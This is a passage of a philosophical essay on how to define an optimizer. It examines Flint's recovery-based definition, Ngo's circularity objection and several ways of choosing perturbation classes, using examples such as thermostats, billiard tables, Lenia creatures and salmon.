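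This depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the wrong button also broke the heater for good, no device could do well in both universes, since it would have to press a button before it had any evidence. Kosoy mentions such "traps" in a footnote and sets them aside. In a class of universes full of traps, people as well as thermostats would fail her criterion, so it needs a class varied enough that a fixed rule fails, but in which a learner can recover from its experiments.

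## Can the class be chosen without deciding in advance what an optimizer is?

Kosoy's criterion needs somebody to supply a class of universes, just as a recovery test needs somebody to supply a class of perturbations. Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can do this without already knowing what an optimizer is. He was the commenter who pointed out that flicking a switch can stop a powerful AI system from optimizing. Step by step, his objection to Flint's definition is:

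1. A tiny change, such as switching a machine off, can turn a strong optimizer into something that doesn't optimize at all.
2. So the raw size of a perturbation does not sort perturbations in a useful way.
3. A useful measure of size has to take account of which parts of the system do the optimizing.
4. But we wanted the definition in order to find out what does the optimizing.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Pressing a power button takes roughly a thousandth of a joule, while lifting a one-kilogram ball a metre up the valley takes about ten joules. Flint's robot can undo the lift but not the button press.

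Step 2 depends on what we want the measure for. Raw size does sort perturbations, and it correctly shows that the robot is fragile to button presses. The sorting looks useless only to someone who already thinks the robot is a better optimizer than the ball and wants the measure to show that. We also can't simply redefine a perturbation's size as the harm it does, because then no perturbation that a system recovered from would count as large.

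Step 3 is the weakest. We could, for example, sort perturbations by how often they happen instead of by size. Even a scale of size fitted to one system need not involve optimizing. The experimenters who compared heat with salt in a gene circuit measured how far each moved the cells towards the boundary between two states. They needed a model of the circuit, but they didn't have to decide which part of the cell was the optimizer.

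Step 4 is not quite fair to Flint, who never promised to find the part that does the optimizing and thinks a tree has no such part. But if step 3 were true, he would be worse off, since he would need a fact that he believes doesn't exist. Still, this kind of circularity need not be fatal. People built thermometers long before they had a good definition of temperature, and then used each to improve the other. We could similarly guess that the robot's casing encloses the optimizer, test the guess, and revise it.

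Ngo has shown that choosing the class requires something the definition doesn't contain, but not that this must be the concept of an optimizer. There are several candidates for what it could be.

### One robust dimension is enough

Ngo's argument doesn't apply to Flint's own rule, that recovery along some dimensions is enough, because the rule doesn't require comparing the sizes of perturbations. The robot still counts as an optimizer despite its off switch if it recovers from some other perturbation.

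But the rule doesn't exclude the billiard table, though Flint thinks it does. Wherever we move a ball, the balls come to rest somewhere. Friction with the cloth slows a rolling ball by roughly a tenth of a metre per second every second, so one moving at a metre per second stops within about ten seconds. Ignoring spin, the state of a table with 15 balls has 60 dimensions, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. If the target set is "every ball at rest, anywhere on the table", the table recovers from changes along the 30 velocity dimensions. Flint counts changes of velocity when he tests the ball in the valley, so he can't easily ignore them here.

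The metal bar passes too. In an insulated iron bar 10 centimetres long, the temperature difference between a warm end and a cool end halves about every 30 seconds. A pattern with ten times as many warm and cool bands fades 100 times as fast.

Flint could answer as he does for the universe. He says the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because almost all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin of attraction. The same holds for the bar if we describe it atom by atom, since nearly all arrangements of its atoms with a given energy have an almost even temperature. The bar qualifies as an optimizing system only if we describe it by its temperature at each point, because even patterns are rare among the possible temperature patterns.

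This answer excludes too much. Another commenter pointed out that the entropy of a closed system tends to increase, so if we count arrangements of atoms, the target set will never be smaller than the basin. The commenter's example was a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores that grows a mushroom. The atoms can form a grown mushroom in far more ways than they can form the original soil with its nutrients intact. The answer would exclude Flint's sealed tree and his building crew for the same reason.

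Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, avoids this problem by looking at open systems. When many starting states lead to one goal, information about the start is lost, and Samengo concludes that goal-directed behaviour always corresponds to an open subsystem whose entropy falls. An insulated metal bar fails this test, because its entropy rises as its temperature evens out. But a hot bar in a cool room loses entropy as it cools, so it passes, with room temperature as its goal. Whether behaviour counts as goal-directed therefore depends on which subsystem we pick out. Samengo regards picking out the subsystem as a creative task of observation that people perform naturally, and adds that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed.

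### Every possible perturbation

Testing against every perturbation would also avoid choosing a class, but then no system would pass unless its target set were the whole configuration space. Some perturbations take the system out of its target set and hold it outside forever.

If only one-off changes of state count as perturbations, a number that can only shrink to zero passes and Flint's builders fail, just as with an unlimited adversary. A sealed chamber that ends up full of uniform gas more or less passes too. Flint keeps the builders from failing by limiting their basin to arrangements that contain "viable humans", so which perturbations count depends on what "viable" means.

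Some experiments suggest that systems that survive more perturbations also tend to be simpler. In the Wolfram Institute's *Towards a Computational Formalization for Foundations of Medicine* (2025), Stephen Wolfram describes evolving model organisms in cellular automata, selecting for how long each pattern lived under random perturbations. Perturbations seemed to disrupt organisms less when their behaviour was simpler, though he compared only a handful. Evolution without perturbations could produce a pattern that lived much longer when left alone.

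The rule needs no prior idea of what an optimizer is, so it too escapes Ngo's argument. It just gives useless verdicts.

### The perturbations that are likely

A probability distribution over perturbations deals with the off switch directly. If someone presses it on one day in 1,000, a robot that copes with everything else succeeds on 99.9 per cent of days. This rate doesn't depend on how little energy the press takes or which part of the robot the switch disables.

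One natural source for the distribution of perturbations is the place where the system operates. How good an optimizer the system is then depends on both the system and the place. The same robot would be a worse optimizer in a nursery, where children press its button every hour, than in a remote valley.

A theory can also take the distribution as given. *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems* (Blumenthal and Reddy, 2026) models a large population of units, such as the cells of a tissue, that exchange signals to keep the population in a desired overall state. Perturbations arrive at random times, and each resets the population to a state drawn from a fixed distribution. Blumenthal and Reddy then work out which signals are best. If the population can use only a few, the best ones carry information about perturbations that are slow to fade by themselves and about those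 that happen often.

A smaller example shows why the distribution of disturbances matters. Suppose a system has to keep two quantities at their targets. After a disturbance, the slow one takes 10 hours to return unaided and the fast one takes 1 hour. The system has a single corrector, which can cut either the slow quantity's return time to 0.91 hours or the fast one's to 0.5 hours. If 10 per cent of disturbances hit the slow quantity and the rest hit the fast one, the average return time is 0.99 hours with the corrector on the slow quantity and 1.45 hours with it on the fast one. If only 2 per cent hit the slow quantity, the averages are 1.00 and 0.69 hours, so the ranking reverses. Which design is more robust therefore depends on how often each quantity is disturbed. Blumenthal and Reddy also leave the desired state outside their model, so both the target set and the perturbation class come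 from outside it.

*Robust Constraint* defines the class of perturbations by what an observer knows. Its basic definition requires a system to be in a target region after a given time, under anything that the observer's knowledge of the environment leaves possible. Suppose a capped bottle stands on a desk. For someone who knows that nobody will enter the room this week, the cap reliably keeps the water in. For someone who knows only that the owner has a cat, it may not, since the cat might knock the bottle onto a hard floor. An observer who knew the whole future would have no perturbations left to test. Choosing the class this way doesn't require the concept of an optimizer, but two people who know different things can reach different verdicts about the same bottle.

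### The perturbations the system was made to withstand

We could make the verdict independent of the observer by taking the class of perturbations from the system's history. Natural selection fitted trees to survive storms and browsing deer, engineers build thermostats to cope with changes in the weather, and programmers train software on known examples. This also excludes pressing the off switch in Ngo's example, because the designers put the switch there to stop the machine and didn't build the machine to withstand it.

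Some systems have no such history. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, rearranges matter into an exact physical replica of him. The replica would recover from every injury and obstacle that Davidson could, but its perturbation class is empty because nothing selected, trained or built it to do so. Any system trivially recovers from every member of an empty class, so the replica counts as an optimizer, and so does a boulder that nobody made.

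A real case comes from Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each cell can take any value between 0 and 1. Some of its patterns, called creatures, move while keeping their shape. The experiments in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* hid regions of the grid, so nearby cells received no information from them. The researchers placed four kinds of creature in each of ten such environments and started them in 360 different directions. Three kinds tended to turn away from the hidden regions, and the fourth died on meeting them.

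Nobody designed or evolved the creatures to turn away from a hidden region. The researchers chose them from a catalogue partly because they were stable, but that selected for surviving where nothing is hidden. If only the perturbations in a system's history count, this behavior is irrelevant to whether the creatures are optimizers, although it is the most interesting thing they do. Filan's worry about trained programs is similar, since it concerns what they do in situations that training never covered.

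Ngo's argument also applies to selection, training and design, which many people would call optimization, so we have to recognize these processes before we can use them. Waves grind soft pebbles to sand and leave the hard ones on the beach, and we could say that the waves have selected pebbles that withstand waves. To deny it, we would have to explain how this differs from natural selection, perhaps by noting that pebbles don't reproduce, and then find a separate account of what engineers do.

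### The perturbations that threaten the system's survival

*A Matter of Time* (2026) offers a principle for choosing the class that does not depend on the past. It treats the goal-directedness of living things as a bias towards maintaining, recovering or creating the conditions for their own continued existence. This goal comes from the system's organization, so it requires no designer or conscious intention. If we turned this into a recovery test, the target set would be the states in which the system can keep itself going, and the perturbations that counted would be those that threatened its ability to do so.

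The tree passes easily, but Flint's robot fails, at least when its target is the ball at the bottom of the valley, because somebody assigned it that goal and the robot's existence doesn't depend on it. Pacific salmon are a harder case. They swim upriver past waterfalls and bears to spawn, and then die. Few animals overcome more obstacles to reach a target, but this target is incompatible with the salmon's own survival. We could say that the family line is the system that keeps itself going, but then we would be choosing the system to get the answer we wanted.

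The principle also requires a way to tell whether the system still exists. In the Lenia experiments, the researchers took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature and measured the farthest any of them strayed from the typical one. They counted a disturbed creature as recovered once it stayed within that distance for a few steps. The creature's own variation set the limit, but the researchers still had to choose how to measure distance. Their measure compares cell values and ignores their positions, so a scrambled creature with the same values would count as intact.

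This principle comes closer than the others to choosing a class without first deciding what an optimizer is. But it requires a prior idea of a living or self-maintaining system, which suits biology better than it suits Flint's computer program.

### No single class

It may be a mistake to look for a single class. We could instead call a system an optimizer only relative to a target set and a perturbation class.

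Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend a similar position about agents. On their starting account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system has any of these four properties depends on a set of choices, which they call a reference frame, and not on the system alone. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless we adopt some principle that rules out such goals. On adaptation, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so we should ask what it is adaptive to. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal version still has to be worked out.

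The comparison with physics is only partly apt. Two people who measure a train's speed from different moving cars can convert one answer into the other, but verdicts about optimizers convert only in special cases. If a system recovers to a target set T from every perturbation in a class D, it also recovers to any target set that contains T, and from every perturbation in any class inside D. So if a bottle cap regains its shape after every light squeeze, we can infer that it does so after the gentlest ones, but not whether a molecule outside the bottle will return.

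Relative verdicts are still objective, because once we fix T and D, the system either recovers or it doesn't. But we have to know which target to ask about. Filan wanted to examine a program and discover a goal that its programmers did not know it had, so he can't begin by specifying the goal.

On this view, somebody still has to choose before the test begins, as Ngo points out, but the choice need not be about optimizers. Whoever asks the question makes the choice. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame well, though they mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one possibility.

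### Degrees of optimization

Flint prefers to treat being an optimizer as a matter of degree. He places the ball alone and the ball with a robot on the same scale of robustness.

But the robot that lifts the ball over barriers will also carry it uphill if a sign in its code flips. To call the system with the robot more robust, we have to decide that barriers matter more than flipped signs. Ngo thinks we can't weigh perturbations like this without knowing which part is the optimizer, so treating optimization as a matter of degree does not avoid his argument.

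In his reply to Ngo, Flint suggested a scale for optimization that compares the size of the target set with the size of the basin and leaves perturbations out. Ngo had imagined a box with a rock in it in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing happens whether the rock is inside the box or outside. Flint said the degree of optimization there is zero, because the target set is as large as the basin. He wanted the scale to give close to zero for a system that merely moves towards higher entropy, and asked whether Ngo knew of a suitable measure.

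A scale of degrees needs a fixed description of the system before it can rank anything, as the metal bar shows. Suppose we divide the bar into 10 segments, each of which can have one of 100 temperatures. Only 100 of the 100¹⁰ patterns are even, so evening out reduces the number of possible patterns by a factor of 10¹⁸, or about 60 bits. With 20 segments, the factor is 10³⁸, or about 126 bits, for the same bar and the same behavior. If we describe the bar atom by atom, the score is close to zero, as before.

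### Looking at the computation inside

Ngo prefers to define optimization by the computation a system performs rather than by outcomes. As a first attempt, he suggested that an agent is an optimizer if it plans towards some goal using abstraction. He noted that this excludes evolution and probably needs broadening, but thought it "better to be vaguely right than precisely wrong". Filan wanted the same kind of definition in 2018. He calls gradient ascent an optimization algorithm because he can see that each step improves the objective a little.

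The strongest case for this approach is a program that optimizes in one go. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, it works out the slope, 2x − 6, sets it to zero, and solves the equation to get x = 3. A commenter on Flint's essay saw no reason to deny that this is an optimizer. But the program never holds a guess that moves towards the answer, so there is nothing for it to correct if we interfere. If we change the slope to 2x − 8 halfway through, it returns 4. No perturbation class that includes such changes will count it as an optimizer, yet solving this sort of problem is what computer scientists mean by optimization. (It doesn't meet Filan's description of gradient ascent either, since it takes no steps. A definition by internal computation would have to cover both.)

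One reader of Filan's post rejected the whole project because he thought optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things they don't understand. He argued that bubbles in boiling water are born, grow, divide and die much as bacteria do, but nobody mistakes them for living things because we know how they work. Filan replied that he understands one standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain options well enough to reproduce it at will, and it still seems to him to be optimizing.

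Another reader proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and connect its sensing to its actions so as to tend to increase some objective. This gives the answers Filan wanted, since a bottle cap senses nothing and a liver senses blood but not a bank balance. A bubble is a doubtful case, because the answer depends on whether we say it could have moved in another direction.

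To say what a thing could have done, though, we have to imagine changing something, and that is a perturbation. This is true even when we read a program's code. Judging by the names in Flint's square-root program, the stored number called "objective" is what drives it. To find out that the program never uses this number, we have to overwrite it or trace what depends on it, which means asking what would change if it changed. These perturbations are smaller and more specific than a shove or a barrier, and nobody has to say how likely they are. But we still have to choose which parts of the machine to vary, and which pattern of responses counts as planning or as improving an objective. The second choice is a decision about what an optimizer is. A definition by computation makes this decision explicit, so it avoids Ngo's circle, but the decision still has to be made in advance.

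Goals may also be hard to find inside a system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the environment partly defines a goal, so a system need not encode the whole of it. A mouse can head for cheese without representing the goal completely, two systems can pursue the same goal by radically different mechanisms, and one system may use several. The paper also reports an attempt to detect goal-directedness with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a system's internal states. Neither linear probes nor more flexible ones learned to do it. This is limited evidence, because a probe can fail when the information is present in a form it can't read. But it suggests that researchers who look inside a system may still have to watch what it does to know what to look for.

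In a later review of his own post, Filan stood by the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the definition he was asking for.
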